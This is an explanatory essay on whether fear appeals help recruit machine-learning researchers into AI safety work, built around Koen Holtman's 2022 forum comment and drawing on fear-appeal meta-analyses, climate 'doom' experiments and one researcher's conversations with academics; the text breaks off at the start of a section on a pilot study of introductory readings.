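# Fear as a way of recruiting AI safety researchers, and the gap between agreeing with the concern and changing career

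## The claim, where it was made and what its terms mean

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including harm their makers did not intend. A large part of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Capabilities research, which many more people work on, aims to make AI systems able to do more. Concern about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, motivates much safety work. People who share this concern want the safety field to grow, and their organised efforts to recruit and support people in it are called field-building.

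Some people who want more AI safety research argue that fear appeals are a poor way to recruit researchers from other fields. A fear appeal is a message that tries to move people by stressing the harm that will follow if they do not act, and it has an obvious attraction when that harm is the death of everyone. The same people also argue that a researcher can sincerely agree that safety deserves more work and still not switch to it, so persuading researchers that safety matters is a different task from recruiting them. Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, made both claims briefly in a 2022 comment on an essay by Thane Ruthenis.

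### The mood of spring 2022

The essay and the comment appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of existential risk from AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) breaks the post's message into three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; that the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival; and that the way to do this is to adopt a mindset Yudkowsky called dying with dignity.

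Log odds account for the strange tone of the post. If humanity survives with probability *p*, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. When *p* is tiny, each doubling of *p* adds about one unit to the base-two log odds, so going from one chance in a million to two in a million counts as much as going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. A person who measures progress this way can keep working without expecting humanity to survive. The post gave this advice to people who already feared the worst, not as a recruiting pitch, and Yudkowsky remarked in it that people do not start making careful decisions just because they are scared.

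In the same month, Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) names the two releases and Yudkowsky's post as the events after which many people became sharply more pessimistic. A small literature on coping followed. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) gathered well over a dozen essays on how to live with the prospect of catastrophe, including one that offered terrified readers a way to leave the discussion altogether. Ladish found the talk of dignity "demotivating and depressing" and preferred the attitude of a losing card player who looks for the few draws that could still win the game.

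The pessimism may not have been widely shared. That April, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2022) leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but cautioned that there was no broad consensus on the probability of doom, and that some who disagreed had not posted about it lately. Prominent pessimism on one forum is weak evidence of what its members thought, and weaker evidence of what machine-learning researchers outside it thought. Holtman's argument starts from this gap between the mood on the forum and what members and outside researchers believed.

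### Ruthenis's essay and Holtman's reply

On 29 May 2022 Ruthenis (2022), in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, called the wider AI research community "an almost-optimal engine of apocalypse". Ruthenis blamed its incentives, since papers succeed by improving measured capabilities and careers depend on papers. Ruthenis also quoted, with some doubt, a figure of 49 units of other research for each unit of safety research. Hardly anybody involved wants to end the world, so there must be some arrangement under which their work would match their wishes.

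Ruthenis gave three reasons to look for it. First, a solution to alignment will help only if people use it, and researchers who cannot accept a little inconvenience for safety now may not later accept a solution that makes training a model 10% more expensive. Second, the field could use many more working hours. Third, time and money spent on alignment are not spent on capabilities.

Ruthenis then sorted the available means into five kinds: direct appeals to researchers and company leaders; indirect appeals, through better jobs or more interesting problems; appeals to the public and to governments; safety projects that suit the industry's present tastes; and attempts to change those tastes. Ruthenis expected direct appeals to be difficult, because most insiders had already heard about AI risk and dismissed it. The essay advised presenting what these people already know in a new way instead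 of repeating it, avoiding talk of superintelligences taking over the world, no longer treating researchers as opponents, and also mentioning the ordinary attractions of a safety job. It later ruled out lying, manipulation or worse, and proposed testing doubtful schemes by asking whether they would still work, and leave the community's credibility intact, if everyone knew the plan and the reasoning behind it. Although the essay opened with the apocalypse, the approach it recommended was close to the opposite of frightening people.

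Several readers welcomed it for that reason. A moderator, evhub, had disliked many recent conversations on LessWrong and thought this one was substantially better. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel guessed that evhub disliked the "apocalyptic /panicky" ones, and evhub replied only with links to three posts. Another commenter, Beeblebrox, complained more bluntly that too much panic and defeatism was harming the community's chances and its members' mental health. These complaints were about how alarm affected people already in the field, while Holtman raised its effect on people outside it.

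Holtman was already working as an AI safety researcher when he or she objected to the use of fear, and did not dispute that the field should exist. Holtman's forum profile lists work as a computing scientist and systems architect, self-funded research on AI safety, and a part in writing technical standards for AI. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Holtman also has a doctorate in software design from Eindhoven University of Technology and previously worked in industrial research and development.

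Holtman's comment first disputes two of Ruthenis's statements, the one about the engine of apocalypse and another about the slow pace of alignment research. Holtman was pleased with the field's progress and observed that such extreme pessimism was a minority opinion even on LessWrong. Disagreement of this sort is almost inevitable, in Holtman's view, because it depends on estimates about the future. It would therefore be difficult to convince most researchers and managers that catastrophe is inevitable, as Yudkowsky had lately come to believe. But a campaign to convince them that the world needs more work on long-term AI risks could succeed, since they can accept that without believing catastrophe is inevitable. Holtman recommended this second approach even to people who think Yudkowsky is entirely right.

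According to the passage most relevant here, whether researchers and managers will change their whole career because they agree with the concern is "a different matter", and most will not. This is a separate problem from getting them to agree, and it needs separate treatment. As a way to solve both problems at once, "making people deeply afraid about the AI apocalypse is a losing strategy".

Holtman's objection is only to using fear to persuade researchers that the concern is right and to get them to change career. Someone could accept the whole comment and still think that stark warnings are useful for a parliament or a newspaper audience. Nor did Holtman say that fear moves nobody. The comment is a considered opinion that cites no study and gives no numbers, and nobody in the thread took it up. It is useful because it clearly separates the two aims, which are easy to confuse when "convincing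 researchers" can mean either.

Ruthenis and Holtman disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Both thought it hopeless to recite the case for doom to experts who had already heard it. Ruthenis even denied that recruitment was the aim, because however many researchers switched to alignment, the rest of a multi-billion-dollar industry would carry on as before. But Ruthenis thought the grim outlook was roughly correct and Holtman did not, and they also disagreed about how much a persuader should ask for. Ruthenis wrote about advocacy again three years later in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), which begins by quoting the old advice on persuasion. The dispute over fear has also continued. *defeatism as disempowerment* (2026) grants that fear-based approaches take the risks seriously, but faults them for acting as if less defeatist language would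 get in the way of that. The essay is about public pressure for regulation, so it considers a much wider audience than Holtman's researchers and managers.

### Four states that are easy to confuse

"Getting researchers on board" can mean at least four things, and a message may achieve one without the others.

*Believing in the risk* means judging that advanced AI carries a real existential risk. People can believe this to different degrees: Holtman believed in the risk enough to work on it unpaid, but rejected the view that disaster was close to certain.

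*Being afraid* is an emotion. It may follow from the belief, and it may fail to.

*Priority agreement* is the judgement that the research field as a whole should put more effort into AI safety. It does not include a view about who should do the work.

*Career change* means switching one's main work to AI safety. Relabeling one's current work does not count, and neither does supporting other people who work on AI safety, though that support may be valuable.

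The difference between believing in the danger and fearing it is clearest among people who already work on the problem. Scammell and DivineMango quote John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, who reports that most people freak out when they first think seriously about alignment, but that someone who wants a challenge responds differently. Wentworth compares the attraction to that of a rickety ladder leading down into a dark tunnel. A researcher like this is calm but convinced of the danger, supports more safety work, and already does it because the puzzle is a good one. A survey that measured commitment by fear would not count this person as committed.

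Calm can also come from treating the risk as one among others. Justis, another writer in the same collection, compared a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, about 1%, and of dying of cancer, about 14%. People plan their lives around such odds without being terrified. Others stay calm by avoiding the thought. Ruby (2025) describes people who correctly believe in doom and try not to think about it, and argues against living like that. The writers in the collection disagree about whether a person who expects catastrophe *ought* to be afraid. One argues for uncoupling one's feelings from the probabilities, while others hold that grief and fear are the rational response to a terrible prospect. For recruitment, it is enough to know that belief does not reliably produce fear, and that mood also affects belief. Ruby notes that a depressed person's predictions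 become more pessimistic.

A person can even do safety research without believing in catastrophe. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented under Ruthenis's essay that machine-learning researchers greatly underrate some methods for improving human supervision of AI systems, even if one ignores existential risk and cares only about near-term usefulness and intellectual interest. A researcher who took up those methods for those two reasons alone would have changed career without fear or a belief in catastrophe, and perhaps without an opinion on how the field should divide its efforts.

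A harder case is an engineer who is frightened of AI and decides that the best place to be is inside a leading AI company, where the important decisions are made. Belief, fear and priority agreement are all present, but whether the move counts as a career change depends on the job. It counts if the engineer joins a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour, but not if they join the team that trains the next, more powerful model, even if they took that job out of fear and hope to argue for caution there.

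Some would dispute that verdict. Wentworth argued in the thread under Ruthenis's essay that people working on alignment need a lead in capabilities, and that a group with the skill to solve alignment's hardest problems would also be much better than mainstream researchers at making AI more capable. On this view, the engineer's new skills are part of what safety requires. Ruthenis agreed that the two kinds of progress are linked but thought the link ran mainly one way, since alignment work also advances capabilities but capabilities work need not do much for alignment. The dispute is unresolved, so the border between the two kinds of research is blurred in places, and the purpose of a person's main work is a better guide to which kind they do than their employer or private motive. The blurred border also lets people relabel existing work as safety research. Mechanistic interpretability, the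 study of what goes on inside a neural network, was in Ruthenis's view the safety topic with the most followers outside the safety community. If a specialist who had studied it for years out of curiosity began calling it safety research, the count of safety researchers would rise without any change in the work being done.

The last example is a computer vision researcher who thinks governments should spend far more on AI safety, tells anyone who asks, and keeps working on computer vision. This is priority agreement only. It can be sincere, just as a heart surgeon can sincerely think the country neglects psychiatry. Holtman had this kind of person in mind, someone whom the calm message convinces but does not bring into the safety field.

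Such a person can still matter a great deal, as Ruthenis's own arithmetic shows. If safety gets 2% of all research hours, those hours would double if every researcher gave it a further 2% of their working time, and nobody would have to change jobs. Ruthenis also thought the total might double or triple if a "significant fraction" of ordinary AI researchers made progress on alignment at 5% of a specialist's rate. That fraction would have to be large, because with 49 ordinary researchers for each specialist, doubling takes about 20 of the 49 and tripling about 40. Both calculations rest on a ratio that Ruthenis did not vouch for, but they show that agreement can be useful without a career change, and that a campaign may be worth running even if it fails to recruit anyone.

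### Three senses of "backfire"

Critics of fear appeals often say that they backfire, and the word covers three different accusations.

A message backfires in the strict sense if it does worse than saying nothing, and in the weak sense if it does worse than a calmer message would have. It backfires in the side-effect sense if it persuades people but they then act in harmful ways.

An invented example shows how the three senses of "backfire" differ. Suppose there are three groups of a thousand machine-learning researchers. The first hears nothing, and ten of its members move into safety work over the next two years. The second hears a sober case for safety research, and thirty move. The third hears that AI will probably kill them and their children. If five of the third group move, the warning has backfired in the strict sense, because saying nothing would have recruited more people. If twenty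 move, it has backfired only in the weak sense, because it recruited more people than saying nothing but fewer than the sober case. If forty move, it has recruited more than either alternative. But if another hundred, equally alarmed, hurry to join companies building the most powerful systems so that the right people get there first, the warning has backfired in the side-effect sense, which a count of safety recruits alone would miss.

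Each accusation needs different evidence. Testing for strict backfire requires a comparison group that received no message. Testing the weak sense requires a comparison with a calmer message of similar length and quality, since otherwise the result may reflect how well each message was written. The side-effect sense requires following people long enough to see what they do. The choice of outcome matters just as much, because the same warning might raise belief and fear, leave agreement about priorities unchanged, and reduce the number of people who change career. Ruthenis also warned that failed attempts at persuasion often make later ones much harder, which a questionnaire handed out at the end of a talk would not detect.

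The weak sense is the most natural reading of Holtman's "losing strategy", because Holtman named a better message in the same comment. The phrase does not require the strict sense. If exactly ten members of the third group had moved, the warning would have wasted effort without doing any damage, and it could still be called a losing strategy.

### Holtman's argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the case against fear as a recruiting tool has five premises.

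1. Researchers can accept that AI safety deserves more work without accepting that catastrophe is likely or inevitable.
2. Most of those who accept it will not move their own work to AI safety.
3. Fear is not needed to bring about priority agreement.
4. Fear does not bring about career change.
5. Fear has costs of its own.

The conclusion is that people who want more safety research should make the modest case for it calmly and treat career change as a separate problem with its own solutions.

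Holtman states the first two premises. The third follows from the first with the small added assumption that a modest case made calmly will win people over in practice. Holtman implies the fourth with the word "losing" but doesn't argue for it. The fifth comes from complaints of panic and defeatism in the same thread and from Ruthenis's worry about damaged credibility, not from Holtman's comment. Without it, the other premises show at most that frightening people is pointless.

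The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and the second supports it less than one might think. Even if most researchers who calmly agree with the concern stay where they are, a defender of blunt warnings can reply that they stay because they are calm, and that a person who felt the danger would not go on working on computer vision. On that account, the gap between agreement and action is the best reason to use fear, whereas Holtman took it as a reason to look elsewhere. Deciding between these views requires knowing what closes the gap, since both accept that it exists.

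The second premise is also weaker than it sounds. "Most will not" could be true even if the safety field gained many recruits for its size, because the field was so small beside the rest. On Ruthenis's ratio, if one in every 49 of the other researchers moved to safety, the field would double in size while 98% of the other researchers stayed where they were. So the share who move matters less by itself than the counterfactual effect, which is the number who move and would not have done so without the message.

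All five premises are claims about how people behave, and the sections below test each one. Surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers are relevant to the first premise, experiments on fear appeals to the third and fourth, and records of who changed career, and after what kind of help, to the second and fourth. Whether the fifth is true depends on what frightened people have gone on to do.

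## What experiments on fear appeals show

Psychologists have been testing fear appeals since the early 1950s, mostly with health messages on topics such as smoking, tooth decay, vaccination and dangerous driving. None of the experiments described here involved persuading scientists to change fields. But they can show whether fear moves people to act and, when it does, what else the message needs. The third and fourth premises of Holtman's argument depend on both.

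### Three accounts of how fear persuades

The simplest account of how fear appeals work is the linear model. Fear is unpleasant, and people can relieve it by following the advice in a frightening message. So the more danger a message depicts, the more likely people should be to follow its advice.

In the curvilinear model, persuasion also rises with fear when the fear is mild or moderate, but it falls past a certain point, so a graph of persuasion against fear looks like an upside-down U. It falls because people start to defend themselves against the message instead of the danger. They stop listening, avoid hearing more, or decide that the speaker is a scaremonger.

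This idea goes back to an experiment that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. They gave secondary-school pupils a mild, moderate or frightening talk on dental hygiene. The pupils who heard the mild one reported the most improvement in how they looked after their teeth. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming topics: inattention; aggression towards the speaker, usually by rejecting the arguments; and avoidance, in which people forget the message, lose interest or play down the threat. Their result does not fit the upside-down U especially well, since the mildest talk did best. It fits only if even that talk was already past the peak.

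Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is among the most widely applied theories in the field, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy). If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. Otherwise, they have a fear they cannot act on, so they control the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it.

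Suppose two machine-learning researchers read the same essay and become equally afraid that AI will kill everyone. One knows of a safety problem that suits her skills and a group working on it. The other thinks nothing anybody does will make a difference, and by the end of the week he has dismissed the essay's author as a crank. Followers of the curvilinear model would say the essay was too frightening and tone it down, whereas followers of Witte would keep it as frightening and add something the second reader could do.

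The claim about efficacy has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that a fear appeal that offers no workable action does worse than the comparison condition, whether that is another message or no message. In the weak form, the appeal only does less good than one that offers a workable action.

### What the pooled experiments found

The largest test of these theories, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a less frightening one or none. Researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

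Tannenbaum and colleagues put these different measures on one scale using a statistic called *d*. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. The average *d* was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. At that value, the average person in the more frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the people in the other group. In the 71 samples that measured fear itself, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00), a much larger effect than they had on persuasion.

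Results differed greatly from study to study, and the averages for particular kinds of message, action and audience give some idea why.

| Kind of study | Average *d* | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message includes none | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
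| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 | 145 |
| General population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 | 45 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

The comparison of high with moderate fear supports neither of the older models. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made it neither more nor less effective on average. But the interval is wide enough that a real effect in either direction is possible, and the 21 samples do not include Janis and Feshbach's experiment.

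Efficacy statements roughly doubled the effect, but messages without them still worked. The data therefore support the weak form of the efficacy claim, that these statements help, and contradict the strong form, that fear appeals need them to work. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but this conclusion is about averages, and some individual samples showed negative effects. In one study that urged people with bulimia to seek help, *d* was −0.60 for the low-efficacy message and 1.40 for the high-efficacy message, though each figure is based on only 22 people.

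The choice of comparison group also limits what can be concluded from the 0.29 average. Tannenbaum and colleagues used a group that received no message if the study had one, otherwise a group that received a neutral message, and failing that one that received a milder warning. The average is therefore good evidence against backfire in the strict sense, where a message does worse than no message. It is weaker evidence about Holtman's proposal, because Holtman wanted a calm message that argues for something, and a neutral text often doesn't try to persuade.

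Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more cautious conclusion two years earlier. They blamed the field's contradictory results on flawed methods, and included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, so that people received a strong or weak threat, with or without a workable remedy. The experiments also had to measure behaviour, since intentions are easier to change. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threatening messages only after a pilot study had shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

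The 0.71 result also weakens the case against using fear. If it holds generally, telling people how to help has no effect on those who see little to worry about, so a recruiter who leaves out the danger will fail too.

Messages without efficacy statements worked in the larger analysis, which seems to conflict with the idea that threat needs efficacy. Part of the explanation may be that Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes and intentions along with behaviour. Also, a message without an efficacy statement does not necessarily leave people feeling helpless. As Witte and a colleague had pointed out, people who hear nothing about efficacy rely on their experience and existing beliefs. Most people already know that vaccines exist and that dentists can fill teeth. They have much less of this background confidence about AI, so the results from messages without efficacy statements may overstate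 how well a warning about AI would work.

In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) asked which kind of efficacy information helps. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, including effects on intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Fear appeals did better when they included information that the recommended action works. Assuring people that they were capable of the action, or showing them how, made no detectable difference.

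Self-efficacy may still matter, because Bigsby and Albarracín coded what the messages contained, and telling people that something is easy may not convince them. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín summarise, looked at what people came to believe. Efforts to raise the sense of risk had an average *d* of 0.98 when they also raised both perceived self-efficacy and response efficacy, against 0.38 when they raised response efficacy. These averages rest on only seven and eight comparisons, but they fit the common-sense view that people need to believe they can do something before they do it.

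There is little evidence on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without. Studies of driving show a similar gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that threatening messages made drivers much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64). But across the 27 driving-safety samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the average effect was only *d* = 0.11, with an interval that included zero.

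Specialists still disagree about whether to recommend fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues reopened the argument in 2018 by claiming that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, which drew at least seven published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which works on drug prevention, rejects them.

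### Doom messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk than tooth decay is, because the harm is collective, much of it lies in the future, and no single person can prevent it. Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether talk of doom helps, and some of the largest experiments on persuasion have tested this.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Afterwards, participants answered questions about their beliefs, the policies they supported and whether they would share climate information on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting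 task, and each page they finished paid for a real tree.

The doom message raised the proportion of people willing to share information by 12.1% over the control group, more than any other intervention did. On the harder task of planting trees, people who received it planted fewer than the control group, who had read a literary passage. It also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Because the control group read nothing about climate, these last two results may be backfire in the strict sense, meaning that the message did worse than no message.

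Both findings have weaknesses. Three interventions besides the doom message also reduced tree planting, including a letter to a child of the next generation and an invitation to work together. All four took longer to complete than the rest, so participants may have run out of patience before they reached the tree-planting task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the doom message was not one of them. They also suggested that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. A later experiment, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found some evidence that doom and gloom messages motivate people to make an effort for the climate, so it remains unclear how these messages affect effort. The drop in policy support depends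 on an estimate of what participants believed beforehand, because the survey did not measure it.

Fear appeals had more success in a second large trial. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or to a control group. Four of the interventions were structured exercises in which people imagined and wrote about a future, either a bad one that inaction could bring or a good one that action could bring, with either themselves or a fictional character living in it. Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other intervention, and it also raised fear, anger and the sense of risk. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future raised intentions less. Neither version of the good future raised them detectably above the control group.

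This is about as close as the climate research comes to a fair test of backfire in the weak sense, because the frightening and hopeful exercises had the same format. The frightening one was more effective. But Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, not behaviour, and they described a bad future that people could still prevent. Their results also complicate the advice about response efficacy, because telling people how much various actions would reduce emissions convinced them that the actions mattered but did not make them more likely to intend to act.

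Some researchers suspect that the kind of fear matters more than the amount. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people in Britain how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, and compared the answers with their support for nine climate policies. People who felt more fear supported the policies more, while those who felt more dread supported them less. The study's press release, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), describes dread as overwhelming fear with a sense of inevitability. This distinction is consistent with Holtman's objection to persuading researchers that catastrophe is inevitable.

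The evidence for this pattern is slight. The study was a survey that did not manipulate fear or dread, and participants reported how they felt in general, not how they felt about climate change. All ten emotions and gender together accounted for about 5% of the variation in policy support. Ten emotions and three outcomes gave thirty relationships to test, and chance alone would make one or two of them look significant. Fear and dread did not predict how many trees people planted. An older American survey, *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, did not find the same pattern. It asked about emotions towards global warming itself, and these accounted for half the variation in policy support. Worry was the strongest predictor, and fear did not predict support once the other emotions were in the analysis. Gradidge and colleagues call for experiments to test whether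 fear and dread cause the difference.

### From a vaccination to a career

A campaigner who frightens people about tetanus can offer a remedy that takes a few minutes, works, and protects the person who accepts it. Someone who frightens a researcher about AI can offer a career change that takes years of retraining, makes the researcher's income less certain, and only very slightly reduces a danger that everybody shares. If the field succeeds, researchers who didn't move will be just as safe as those who did. Any frightening appeal to change career is therefore weakest on response efficacy, the kind of efficacy that Bigsby and Albarracín found to matter in a message.

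Recruiters cannot simply add the missing reassurance, because they may not believe it. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post contained about as much threat and as little efficacy as a message can have, so on Witte's model it would make a poor recruiting pitch, though it wasn't meant as one. Ladish's card player example kept most of the threat but added something to do. A recruiter who shares Yudkowsky's forecast can honestly say about that much. A more optimistic recruiter can honestly promise more, and so can make a better fear appeal.

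The difference between one-time and repeated actions also counts partly against fear here. A researcher may decide to change field in a single evening, but has to keep acting on that decision for years, long after the fear has worn off. A career change is therefore more like taking up exercise than getting vaccinated, and the lower figure of 0.21 is the better guide. The first steps, however, can be one-time actions. Tannenbaum and colleagues classed signing up for a training session as one-time, and booking a place at a safety workshop is similar. If fear is useful in recruitment, it is probably for getting people to take a small step like this, and something else would have to keep them going.

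In the same analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked separately at messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something they took pride in, such as a suntan or a daring style of driving. The 18 samples had an average *d* of −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18. This doesn't prove that the messages did harm, and the difference from other messages was not statistically significant. But this is one of the few groups in which fear showed no sign of working. It may also be the most relevant result for researchers, because a successful machine-learning researcher is in a similar position when told that the work that made their name may kill everyone.

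The audience differs too. More than half the samples consisted of university students, and the average age across the samples was about 23. The effect was less than half as large in the general population as in students. These results can't be used to predict how experts react when someone tries to frighten them about their own subject. Most people who read a leaflet on tetanus have no independent opinion about the bacterium, whereas an AI researcher can examine the argument and find it weak. In Witte's model, a researcher who finds it weak stops at the first judgement and doesn't become afraid. From outside, this looks the same as the defensive denial that Janis and Feshbach described, so a campaigner who assumes every sceptical expert is frightened will misjudge many of them.

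If the health results carried over in full, a fear appeal would increase the number of researchers moving into AI safety by roughly half or more, though nearly all researchers would still stay where they were, as Holtman predicted. Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios to *d* by taking the logarithm and dividing by 1.81. By the reverse conversion, a *d* of 0.29 multiplies the odds of acting by about 1.7, and a *d* of 0.21 multiplies them by about 1.5. If ten researchers in a thousand would have moved into safety anyway, a fear appeal would raise the number to between 15 and 17. This estimate is generous, because *d* includes changes in attitude that require no sacrifice.

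Demanding and lasting action may require more than any message. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 students in the Netherlands who were given a six-week course of interactive lessons on climate action with 27 who did not take it. The course increased advocacy, activism and civic participation. The groups were very small, and students are not mid-career scientists. But six weeks of lessons and activities is much closer to the support a career change requires than five minutes of alarming text.

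### Which kinds of backfire the experiments support

Frightening messages do not generally backfire in the strict sense. Across hundreds of samples they did better than the alternatives on average, and even those without efficacy statements did some good. The exceptions include the results on tree planting and climate policy. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a third, a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. In two of these three cases, the message seems to have done harm either among people who already doubted the cause or by affecting a belief it did not address. This is a reason to be careful with sceptical researchers, but it does not show that fear repels people in general.

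The experiments give little more support to the weak sense as a general claim. Moderate and high fear did about equally well, and in Sinclair and colleagues' trial imagining a bad future did better than imagining a good one. The experiments do support the narrower complaint that fear without a believable remedy does much less than fear with one, and may not change behaviour at all. Holtman's "losing strategy" is therefore too sweeping if it means that fear cannot move people to act, but it fairly describes a message that tells researchers they are doomed and gives them no good reason to think that their joining would help. None of these experiments tested whether a calm argument would recruit more researchers than a frightening one with a credible plan attached.

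The experiments provide almost no evidence about the side effects of fear appeals. Researchers measured whether people did, or intended to do, what the message recommended, usually on the same day, and rarely looked at what else they did. Side effects could matter more in AI than in smoking, because a frightened AI researcher could join the race to build the technology, while a frightened smoker has few ways to harm other people's lungs.

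## How machine-learning researchers respond to alarm

The evidence on how AI researchers respond to alarm is much thinner than the health and climate research. It consists of one doctoral student's conversations, a pilot study in which about 28 researchers rated introductory texts, a reading test that 87 people finished, and some large opinion surveys. The conversations and the pilot date from 2022, before ChatGPT (which OpenAI released on 30 November that year) changed what researchers thought about AI. They are better evidence about people first encountering the idea of AI risk than about researchers today.

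### A doctoral student's conversations

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, described between 100 and 200 conversations. The count is approximate because it includes short chats, group meetings and invited talks. Most of the conversations were with doctoral students, and the rest were with people ranging from undergraduates to professors. Some took place beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", at two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 machine-learning students.

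Most listeners were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected, but they disliked alarm and took Hobbhahn less seriously when the case for safety began with existential risk. Technical openings went better, such as the fact that nobody can see inside a neural network well enough to explain what it does, or that a system can fail on data unlike its training data. In one successful pitch, Hobbhahn asked people to think about how good GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already was, to imagine ten more years of progress, and to consider what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled the result. That was usually enough to make them feel that somebody should work on the problem.

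One reader pointed out that the poster itself mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that counted as alarmism. Hobbhahn answered that many of the conversations did get to existential risk, but only after about half an hour, and that the mistake was to start there. It was also more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction and that experts are very unsure than to say "We're all gonna die". Speakers can follow this advice about order and confidence without hiding the danger, and the advice about confidence matches Holtman's.

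Reactions also varied with career stage. Bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive, though they were years away from doing research. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments and often wanted to know how to help, but many had already committed to another topic. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the quickest to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued. Those who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform the world soon.

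Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people to work on AI safety, but came to think this was the wrong aim. Almost nobody reorganises their life after one conversation, so nearly every conversation felt like a failure. Trying to convince people also made Hobbhahn less willing to listen to criticism, and made listeners feel they were being sold something. Hobbhahn switched to explaining why some people work on safety, then describing research the listener could realistically take up, and leaving the decision to them.

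In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn reported that people had become much more receptive, though by then the audience had changed from academics to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. Hobbhahn found that they immediately grasped the basic worry, that building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it is "quite intuitively scary". This suggests that a frightening idea can be an advantage with people who have no technical picture of AI to compare it with. Still, probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did.

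All this comes from one person's memory of conversations, which nobody recorded or counted by type of opening. Hobbhahn found that the conversations became easier over about three years, but could not tell whether the arguments had improved, AI had become more impressive, or people were showing him more respect because he was more senior and practised. The comparison between openings has the same weakness, because a speaker who learns to avoid alarm is also getting better at speaking.

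### Eight readings

For a pilot study published in December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2021. About 28 of them read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety, in a set order. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

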